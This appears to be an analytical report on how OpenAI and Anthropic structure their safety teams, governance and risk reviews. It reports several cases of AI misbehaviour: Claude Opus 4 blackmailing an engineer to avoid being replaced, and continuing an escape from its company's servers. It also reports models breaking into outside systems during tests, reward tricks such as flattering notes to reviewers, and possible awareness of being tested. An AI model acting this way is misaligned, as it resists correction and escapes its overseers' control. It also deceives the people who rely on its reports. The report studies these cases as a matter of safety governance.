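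The Preparedness team focused on nearer-term risks. Roth (2023), in *OpenAI forms new team to assess ‘catastrophic risks’ of AI*, reported that the team's subjects would include nuclear threats. Madry, an MIT professor, was its first head. In December 2023, OpenAI published a framework for rating models from low to critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

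Weng had joined OpenAI in 2018 to work on robots. Her Safety Systems team trained models to refuse dangerous requests, built filters and tested products before launch. She said the team had more than 80 people when she left, which probably made it the largest of the three.

Sutskever reported to Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other reporting lines are less clear. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, frequently had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. She could do so without involving Altman or the board.

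### The end of Superalignment

Superalignment lost its influence with OpenAI's leadership months before it closed. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, reversed himself under pressure and never returned to the office, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack about AI and capitalism. That left Leike in charge of the team, and he had long disagreed with management about the company's priorities.

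Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then folded the Superalignment team into its wider research groups, as Goldman and Kahn reported. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research but left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. Sutskever started a company, Safe Superintelligence.

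OpenAI closed the team only after its leaders had stopped trying to run it. It could instead have appointed new leaders and kept the staff together, with their claim to the computing power it had promised them. Once the researchers had moved to other groups, no single manager was responsible for the four-year goal.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

AGI Readiness was a policy group led by Miles Brundage. It studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could cope with AGI, and Brundage advised the company's executives and board. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, saying that the limits on what he could publish had become too much. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree.

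According to Brundage's farewell message, reprinted in The Obsolete Newsletter, the economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, some projects went to Mission Alignment, and the remaining staff joined other teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, resigned within weeks. She told colleagues that with the team gone, she no longer saw a place for herself to do this kind of work at OpenAI. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* covers her resignation and other exits.

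Meyer offers a more ordinary explanation for Brundage's exit. Brundage's job had narrowed for years as OpenAI hired senior people from government and politics to handle policy. Early employees of fast-growing technology companies often lose duties this way, which people in Silicon Valley call "getting layered". This may well explain why Brundage was unhappy, but not why OpenAI closed the team, because the newcomers mostly dealt with governments and the public, while Brundage advised OpenAI about its own shortcomings.

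Altman announced Mission Alignment on September 25, 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving, according to Platformer. He told staff that the team's head, Joshua Achiam, would report directly to him, a shorter reporting line than most safety leaders have had.

The team's purpose was less clear. Platformer describes it as promoting OpenAI's mission, while *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". A team of seven could hardly have done the second job for the whole company. OpenAI had moved Superalignment's research into other groups four months before it created Mission Alignment, so The Next Web's description of the team as Superalignment's successor is misleading.

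OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment after about 16 months and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He left in July 2026. Any AGI Readiness project that had moved to his team and was still running when the team closed had to move again. Achiam's direct access to Altman didn't prevent the closure, and a team that depends on one executive's interest may be especially easy to close when that interest fades.

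### Preparedness under three heads

Preparedness lasted longer than Superalignment, but its heads seldom stayed long. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned Madry, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Altman then wrote that Candela and Weng were taking over the team as part of unifying the company's safety work. Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day.

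A former senior employee told Obsolete, the same newsletter under a shorter name, that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". One anonymous colleague's opinion is weak evidence, particularly as Weng managed far more people, but it suggests that Madry's authority depended partly on his personal standing, which his successor would not have inherited.

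Candela gave up the post in March 2025. He had gone 11 years without writing code for work and wanted to build things again, so he became an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. Nothing in his account suggests that OpenAI pushed him out.

OpenAI did not publicly replace him for about ten months. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams, including those for capabilities, evaluations and protections, now shared the preparedness work. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group, used test results to decide which protections were needed, and the company planned to rotate the chair every year.

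The testing continued without a head of preparedness. In July 2025 OpenAI treated a new ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology and added protections before launching it. It was also about to give a coding model its first "high" rating in cybersecurity when Dylan Scandinaro's appointment to the post became public in February 2026. Staff still reached inconvenient results while the post was vacant, though outsiders can't tell whether they missed others.

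Scandinaro came from Anthropic, where he had worked on AI safety. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said they would make changes across the company. Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and wrote that there was little time. OpenAI had left the post empty, and its decision to fill it with a competitor's specialist suggests that it did not simply want less safety work. But it changed his job within six months.

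### The merger of July 2026

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Weng in 2024. The Next Web reports that his responsibilities included model alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and training with rule-based rewards, in which a model scores answers against written safety rules. By 2026 he therefore oversaw work that OpenAI had once divided among several teams.

When Mark Chen merged safety into research, he chose Glaese, a safety specialist, to run both. She was already vice president of research and head of alignment, according to Zeff. Earlier, at DeepMind, she had led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow explicit rules. Jain had also led safety teams before she became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

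Weng had the title of vice president of research and safety for about three months in 2024, although The Next Web describes Glaese's post as new. The Next Web also notes that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. OpenAI changed the first arrangement, so the 2026 one may not last either.

OpenAI said in July that it was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke. By mid-August a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". Meanwhile Axios, citing Wired, reported a messy reorganization of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models.

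### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI denies the Financial Times report of August 2026 that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. Other outlets repeated the story, including The Verge (*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*), CTech (*OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*) and The Next Web. They all relied on the Financial Times, so they don't independently confirm it. The Next Web later admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial on August 18.

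The two accounts agree that different senior people now lead the work on biological risk and on cybersecurity. OpenAI says that they report to Jain, along with a third leader who covers AI self-improvement (models that help build better models). The Next Web reports that nobody appears to have lost a job and that Scandinaro now works on self-improving AI. If so, OpenAI reduced his role to roughly a third of its preparedness work about five months after hiring him to run all of it.

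They disagree about whether these people still form a team. OpenAI's statement says that they do but names no head of Preparedness, though Jain may fill that role herself. Reporting to the same executive doesn't make people a team, since two departments can do that without ever sharing documents. The company could settle the matter by saying whether Preparedness has its own head, members and budget, and whether anyone below Jain reads all the test results together.

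How much OpenAI changed also depends on the starting point. By the spring of 2025 it had already divided preparedness work among several teams by function, with some measuring capabilities and others designing protections. In 2026 it divided the work by danger instead, using the three categories its revised framework had tracked since April 2025. A biology specialist can now follow one risk from the first test to the final filter, which may be an improvement on 2025. But OpenAI no longer has one person whose job is to consider all the dangers together, as it did in the months when Scandinaro ran all of this work.

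### Weakening or ordinary reorganization?

The two readings are partly compatible, because one is mostly about effects and the other about motives. A company can weaken its safety teams without meaning to. Changes in the teams' responsibilities, seniority, size and leadership are fairly good evidence of the effects, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI made those changes.

OpenAI cut back its safety work on the distant future the most. It closed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and no other team took over the full remit of any of them. When The New Yorker asked to speak with researchers on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. The representative was probably badly informed, since OpenAI had a head of alignment and still published alignment research.

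Work on models close to release has grown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out protections for three stages: containment during research, testing and monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after launch. Work on persuasion shrank when the revised framework of April 2025 stopped tracking it as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other rules.

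**Seniority.** In 2023 a board member and chief scientist helped to lead the long-term safety work. In 2026 Jain had two people between her and Altman, because Glaese reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint. The most senior person who works only on safety clearly ranks lower than before. Glaese has more practical power than most earlier safety heads because she also runs research and can order changes in training that they would have had to request. But nobody who works only on safety has the rank to argue with her as an equal.

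Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that, by his estimate, OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. Meanwhile, the company more than doubled in size, from about 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 in October 2024, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. If Kokotajlo was right, the share of employees working on AGI safety fell from about 4% to 1%, though his figures and the company totals are for slightly different dates. Weng's count of more than 80 people in Safety Systems that autumn suggests that safety staff as a whole grew. The two counts are compatible because Kokotajlo was counting people who worried about future systems, while most of Weng's staff worked on current ones.

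The Preparedness team had three heads between October 2023 and July 2026. They served less than eight months each on average, and the post was empty for about ten months. Turnover was similarly fast on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board. Five staff members joined the committee alongside directors in May 2024, and only two still had the same or similar jobs by April 2025, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A former employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

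The turnover did less damage than one might expect from these numbers, because most successors already knew the work. Candela, Heidecke, Glaese and Jain were all at OpenAI before their promotions. Lists of departing safety leaders also mix very different jobs. Gizmodo defines the category loosely and includes Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health. Kommersant's headline, *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, calls David Robinson the head of OpenAI's safety department, but Tom's Hardware gives his title as safety transparency lead.

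People outside safety left quickly too. The Obsolete Newsletter found that of 29 OpenAI employees who had co-written papers with Brundage in 2019 and 2020, only five were still at the company in October 2024. That is equivalent to losing roughly 30% a year. The group isn't typical of OpenAI, because many of them cared about safety and several left together to found Anthropic. But Business Insider counted 12 executives who left in the first eight months of 2026, including the chief revenue officer, who left after only eight months.

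OpenAI's robotics team may be the best comparison, since nobody thinks the company disbanded it to escape its oversight. UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI moved the team's researchers into Chen's core research group and its other staff into the product organization. The company said this would speed up its robotics work. It had closed one robotics team in 2020 and started another in 2024. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a person familiar with OpenAI's research said that life outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political".

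These parallels make it less likely that OpenAI singled out safety, but ordinary reorganization could still weaken its safety teams, even if every executive involved meant well. Executives notice when a robotics team loses its leader because the robot arrives late, whereas a safety team without a leader may overlook a danger, and executives may see only that the launch went smoothly. A safety leader without a veto also depends on being trusted, and earning that trust usually takes longer than eight months.

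The public record contains no clear case of OpenAI removing a safety team's leader for objecting to something, and critics would need one to show that it weakened its safety teams deliberately. Sutskever, Leike and Brundage resigned, and Candela says he chose to go back to coding. Madry is the most likely example, because OpenAI moved him amid growing public concern about its safety practices, but nobody has shown that he had opposed a launch. The three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 dispute its explanation, and none of them led one of these teams.

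## How Anthropic organizes its safety work

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company around AI safety, and some of them hold its most senior safety posts. The company only partly separates the people who build its models from those who judge whether the models are safe. It has specialist safety teams and an officer who must approve launches, but that officer also helps run its research. The founders' admirers can argue that Anthropic needs less separation than its competitors because many of the people who build its models joined out of worry about the risks of such models.

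### The safety teams

The Alignment Science team looks for signs that models pursue goals nobody intended. Jan Leike joined Anthropic to do this work after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The related Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in its colleagues' arguments that a model is safe.

Interpretability researchers, led by co-founder Chris Olah, try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity rather than its answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, after Claude models broke into three outside companies' systems during tests, investigators began inspecting the models' internal state to find out whether they had known the systems were real.

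The frontier red team tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. In 2025 it had about 15 members and belonged to the policy department under Jack Clark, another co-founder. This placement is unusual for a technical team, and it meant the testers did not report to the people who train the models. In March 2026 Anthropic made the team part of a new Anthropic Institute, also under Clark, together with groups that study AI's effects on the economy and society.

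Anthropic also has safeguards and security teams. In 2026 the security team had more influence over other departments than most safety teams get. In early April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defenses, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to agree, because anyone who stole its models' weights would have its main product.

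Other safety staff work inside training, where they check reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks and scoring rules from which a model learns. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it stopped all changes to them for about a month. Its environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the system, found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and allowed those back only once they were fixed. The people who had built the environments did much of the repair work. Supporters of embedding recommend something close to this arrangement, in which specialists set the standard and engineers fix their own work before a model is finished.

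### The responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's most powerful safety post is responsible scaling officer, the person who carries out the company's safety framework. Co-founder Sam McCandlish held it first, while he was chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder, took over in October 2024, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. Anthropic was also recruiting a head of responsible scaling at the time to take on some of the daily coordination.

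Kaplan already had another large job. He was chief science officer by December 2023, when he submitted a *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Kaplan, 2023) to the US Senate. He is known for his research on scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves when its developer adds computing power and data. He therefore understands the models he has to judge extremely well, and few colleagues could mislead him about a test result. But he is also judging the product of research he helps to direct, and like the other founders he owns part of the company.

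The officer's duties, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), go well beyond signing off launches:

- approving decisions to develop or release a model, where the policy applies
- checking that major contracts, such as partnerships to distribute a model, comply with the policy
- making sure the safety work has enough resources
- receiving reports that someone has broken the policy
- proposing changes to the policy, and deciding what it means when the wording is unclear

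These duties give one person a lot of discretion. The officer interprets any ambiguous threshold and then helps decide whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026, in April and July. Under the July wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic reasons, sensibly, that the threshold should catch the start of runaway acceleration. Still, the officer and the chief executive propose such changes to the threshold and are also bound by it. The board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that elects directors.

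The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, sets his pay or can dismiss him. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, probably manages Kaplan, since Kaplan is one of his senior executives. The two decide together whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether Anthropic's plans for a model can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. If both must approve, Kaplan can hold up a launch, but he would be refusing a request from the person who presumably decides whether he keeps the job.

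### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. The hardest safety question was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For any model that could, the policy then in force required a detailed argument that it was not secretly working against the company. Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that this was getting difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the previous version, whether or not the new model could automate this work.

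Anthropic published the sabotage report on February 10, five days after customers began using Opus 4.6. In the report, it argued that the model did not pose a significant risk of acting on its own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Two weeks later, the company rewrote its policy and published its first general Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6 and its other models. It now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with separate updates when a new model is much more capable.

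Anthropic specialists draft a risk report, and other employees review it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The specialists may revise the draft in response. Amodei and the scaling officer then receive the report and the criticism and decide whether to approve it. The reviewers can embarrass the specialists by pointing out a bad argument, but they have no authority to delay approval.

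Anthropic practiced this process in 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review, METR wrote an outside one, and Anthropic published both. The Stress-Testing team and METR could read everything left out of the public version, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the omissions were justified (Anthropic, 2025). Reviewers who can publish objections under their own names have some power even without a vote, because executives know that outsiders will read those objections.

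METR also examined the Opus 4.6 case in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, with access to redacted passages and a draft of the internal review. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

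Sixteen people are too few to settle such a question. Even if 17% of the staff thought the answer was yes, 16 people picked at random would all answer no about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). The respondents also worked for the company whose launch depended on the answer. They were probably the best judges available, since few outsiders know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does. But an independent team could at least have chosen the respondents, written the questions and kept the answers anonymous.

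Internal review does not catch everything. In April 2026 Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. Three days later it added a clarification that its staff had tested the monitoring system by attacking only one key component. Readers of the first version could have thought the monitoring was much better tested than it was.

By August the company had added Claude as a reviewer, and its next Risk Report included Claude's review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits that review with raising a real concern that training may improve a model's results on the company's alignment tests without making it equally safe elsewhere. Claude can criticize Amodei's decisions without risking a promotion. But the report mainly examines whether Claude models might deceive the company, which makes one of them a strange choice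 of reviewer. Claude can be a useful addition to the human critics but would be a poor replacement for them.

### How staff can report a breach

Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments lists three internal ways for employees to raise a safety concern. They can use an emergency alert for harmful use of a product, a general forum for suggestions, or an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the scaling policy. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded reporting policy, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is helpful because an engineer who is unsure may not want to accuse anyone.

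Employees can take a complaint to the scaling officer, but they must also be able to take it to an executive who does not work under him. If the complaint is about the officer himself, at least one recipient must be a director. The scaling policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the same decisions as the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who complained and update the board quarterly on all complaints, including those it could not substantiate. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk.

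Anthropic's board receives reports from the company's anonymous channel, mostly as summaries. The *Right to Warn* signatories wanted such channels to reach regulators and an independent body too, but Anthropic's does not. However, the company promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An employee whose concern isn't resolved internally can therefore criticize Anthropic openly, although confidentiality rules may still prevent her from publishing the evidence.

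The company also reviews its own compliance. Its first review, in 2024, found that one set of tests was three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. An outside firm must now check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The firm does not check whether the decisions were right, so Anthropic could pass even if it followed those procedures and approved a dangerous model.

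### What the board and the trust receive

The trust is more independent than the scaling officer because its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and it has the right to elect a majority of the board. How useful that independence is depends heavily on what the trust learns and when.

| Recipient | What Anthropic promises to provide |
|---|---|
| Chief executive and scaling officer | The draft risk report and internal criticism, for approval |
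| Board | The approved report and criticism, quarterly updates on reported breaches, and policy changes for approval |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The approved report and criticism, regular briefings, and consultation on policy changes |
| At least 200 employees | The full risk report |
| All staff with regular clearance | The report with minimal redactions |

The board and the trust normally receive a risk report only after the executives have approved it. They can question the decision, but by then the model may be in use. However, both bodies must approve the report first if Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports let the company signal that the whole industry's risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to continue. Executives most need someone else to check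 their reasoning in that situation, so the exception is well chosen. But the policy doesn't say who decides whether the comparison with competitors played a major part, and if the executives do, they have some control over whether they need permission.

Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. The reviewing organization cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. These conditions are stricter than those the company applies to its scaling officer. The trust had not demanded a review when Anthropic published its August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time. The trustees may have had good reasons to wait, but without an outside review they depend largely on what management tells them. Schuett had the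 same concern about part-time directors.

The policy also requires quarterly updates on reported breaches only for the board, so a trustee who wanted to know whether employees had complained might have to ask a director or an executive.

### Does a company founded on safety need less separation?

Anthropic's actions in early 2026 are the best evidence that a shared purpose helps. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned tricks to earn reward, such as writing flattering or excuse-filled notes to an imaginary reviewer. Two months later it froze its training environments and moved product engineers to security. None of these steps required a separate department to overrule the researchers. Leaders who did not care about safety would probably have given in to the pressure to keep going, and a safety chief outside research might have noticed the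 problem too late.

Founders in safety posts are also harder to remove than hired managers. Amodei could replace Kaplan as scaling officer, but he would be demoting a co-founder whom much of the staff respects, and they would want to know why. OpenAI's preparedness heads, who seldom stayed long, had no comparable standing.

But Amodei and Kaplan are also responsible for the models' commercial success. Customers buy what Kaplan's researchers produce, and investors expect Amodei to sell more of it. They may be sincerely concerned about catastrophe and still be subject to the bias Schuett describes. Sincere founders may even trust their own judgment too much. If they believe the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, almost any delay can look dangerous, because it would help a less careful competitor. People at other companies can believe the same about their own companies.

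Anthropic's lapses in 2026 suggest that its safety work also has gaps in coverage, a weakness that has less to do with motives. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access, ran from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons. The filters ran on released products, but contractors who help train models are not customers, so responsibility for filtering their chats may have fallen between two teams. In the same period, Anthropic's security effort largely overlooked tests that outside firms ran for the company. Anthropic had usually checked only a sample of the transcripts afterwards, which is why nobody noticed that models had reached real companies' systems.

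Everyone involved could have cared about safety and still assumed that someone else was covering these areas. A separate safety team might also have missed them, since it might have drawn its list of risks from the same colleagues. The lapses are a better argument for internal audit than for a separate safety team, because auditors could look for activities that no team has checked.

Human reviewers also dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic has not said whether the reviewers worked for the teams that built the environments. They may simply have been overwhelmed, because problems were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. If so, the reviewers' sense of mission did not prevent a training schedule set by others from weakening their checks.

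It is harder to tell whether a shared outlook has discouraged dissent. After the break-ins, Representative Greg Casar's office complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it about such an incident. If someone had and managers ignored the warning, that would be strong evidence that Anthropic needs a team that can bypass them. If nobody had, it is more likely that employees did not see the danger, in which case a safer way to complain would not have helped.

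Anthropic's internal process can produce unwelcome conclusions. After the incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty about how its models behave, and repeated the higher rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz was impressed by how many failures the August report disclosed, including a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. But the company reconsidered the rating only after it discovered the break-ins.

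In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that by the time AI can automate most AI research, a developer should be able to stop any insider, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how its models may be used. Anthropic thus accepts that leaders' good intentions are not enough for the most dangerous systems, though it says it cannot promise to meet all the recommendations alone.

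Growth will also make it harder to rely on a shared purpose. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, so anyone in that large group could check the reasoning and object. It now has to show them to at least 200 people, and it cited its growth as one reason for the change. Some of what it withholds from other employees may be sensitive enough to justify this, but those employees will have to take part of the safety case on trust, much as outsiders do.

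## Whether long-term alignment research should sit apart from launch safety

Anthropic's alignment researchers have two jobs that compete for their time. They study how people might control AI systems much more capable than today's, and they help to find out whether the next Claude is fit to release. Other frontier developers that do both kinds of work also have to decide whether the same people should do them. The work differs in more than its deadlines:

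| | Long-term alignment research | Launch safety |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Years, for systems nobody has built | Weeks or months, for the next release |
| Methods | Experiments on stand-ins for future systems, such as a model deliberately trained to hide a goal | Tests of the actual model, changes to its training, filters |
| Sign of success | The method still works on more capable models | The model meets the company's thresholds and causes few incidents |
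| Computing power | A steady supply for many months | Large bursts before a release |

Success is much harder to show in long-term alignment research than in launch safety, because nobody can yet test methods for controlling superhuman systems on a real one. A manager comparing the two therefore gets test scores from the launch team and mostly arguments from the researchers.

### How launches take people from research

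Launch work tends to displace long-term research because someone is waiting for the launch. Suppose a researcher spends six weeks helping with each launch. If the company releases two models a year, she has 40 weeks left for her own research, in stretches of 20 weeks. If it releases six, she has 16 weeks left, in gaps of less than three weeks, which is too short for most serious experiments. This can happen without anyone deciding to end her research, because each request for help is reasonable and refusing one might make a product less safe.

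Sam Altman sent a "code red" memo about improving ChatGPT in December 2025, and OpenAI then cut research outside language models, according to Dataconomy. Mark Chen said OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research, but alignment projects whose results may be years away are easy to postpone when a company is focused on improving a product.

A separate team with its own head and budget can turn down such requests. How much that matters depends partly on how soon very capable systems arrive. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought AGI was still decades away. If they are right, protecting time for long-term research is less urgent.

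Separation can also cause researchers to lose touch with the models their company is training. They may have to experiment on older or smaller models without knowing what is in the current training data, and offer a method to engineers who never asked for it. Long-term research has been useful when it reached products. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people working on AGI safety.

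### From a blackmail test to a released model

Anthropic's work on blackmail is an unusually well-documented case of long-term alignment research changing a product. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company carried out its first broad alignment assessment, a search for hidden goals, deception and sabotage. Anthropic said that concerns about misalignment had been speculative but were becoming more plausible as models grew more capable. The assessment built on long-term research, including a study of how to uncover a goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Staff ran tests throughout the later stages of training.

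In one test, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with another AI system and that he was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him, and did so in 84% of trials even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. The testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, so the figure is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

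Anthropic found some problems in Opus 4 too late to fix them properly in that model. When testers told Opus 4 that it had already copied itself out of the company's servers, it generally carried on with the escape. Anthropic added training against this behavior very late, and released the model with the behavior largely still present because it believed its security could prevent a real escape.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic then looked for the cause of the blackmail. They considered three explanations:

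- Safety training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior.
- The behavior had spread from training in other skills.
- Safety training had left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI.

The evidence mostly pointed to a gap in safety training as the cause of the bad behavior. Nearly all of the training meant to make the Claude 4 models harmless consisted of conversations with a user, but in the blackmail test the model used tools and acted alone. Further safety training also reduced the bad behavior, which would be surprising if safety training had caused it.

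The researchers tried several fixes on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that misbehaved in 22% of trials across three tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining a similar temptation, which only reduced the rate to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. A very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on this set also behaved better on a broader set of tests, so it had probably learned something more general than how to pass the original three.

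Anthropic's released models followed the same progression. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Anthropic used the broader methods in Opus 4.5 and every production model after it. The *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 is dated November, six months after Opus 4 came out.

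A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 may have behaved well only because it recognized the test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it withheld the model's full results because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic finished Haiku 4.5's initial training before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the model had not read about it at that stage, but it later trained on similar scenarios.

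Supporters of joined teams can point out that the cause was in Anthropic's own training data, which researchers elsewhere could not have examined. Jan Leike and Chris Olah, both better known for longer-term research, are among the paper's co-authors. Supporters of separate teams can also cite this case, because staff who only had to prepare the next launch might well have stopped once training on similar scenarios had brought the blackmail score close to zero. Anthropic released two models with that narrower fix before it used the better one.

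Research can also affect a product by accident. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted like a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's papers, probably because their training data included transcripts that the company had published with the paper. Anthropic largely removed the behavior before release. Staff who know the research are more likely to recognize this kind of problem.

### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic divide the work

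OpenAI has moved furthest from dividing safety work by time horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that after the company dissolved Superalignment, its team for future systems, some of the remaining researchers joined teams where they could work on similar projects. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, later said about 200 people there worked on safety. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he added that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done, but he did not say how much OpenAI had dropped.

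Google DeepMind has kept a separate team for existential risks, led by Rohin Shah, but some of its members now work with Gemini's engineers. Anthropic also has research teams outside model training and regularly draws on their findings and staff to improve Claude. Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published too little about long-term alignment research for a useful comparison.

No company has run separate and joined teams side by side. OpenAI had both arrangements at different times, but its leaders, staff and models changed as well, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The blackmail case can't show whether a separate team would have found the same fix more slowly, or a better one. Companies are also more likely to publish research that improved a model than to describe a good method that engineers ignored or a project that stopped because its staff were moved to a launch.

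Counting how many new alignment projects change a released model within a year would favor teams joined with launch safety over separate ones, even if a company assigned the projects at random, because the count rewards work on current models. A fair test of long-term research would have to wait for the systems it is meant to control, and its results would come too late to help.

### Freedom to publish bad news

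Another argument for separation is that researchers should be able to publish results that embarrass their employer. A researcher whose manager is about to launch a model has a reason to delay a paper about the model's faults. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish, and that this had a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI. Altman also reproached Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticized the company, according to Fortune (2024).

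Separation alone doesn't give a team control over what it publishes, because the team still needs the company's permission. Miles Brundage's group at OpenAI and Google's Ethical AI team were both separate, and both faced limits on what they could publish.

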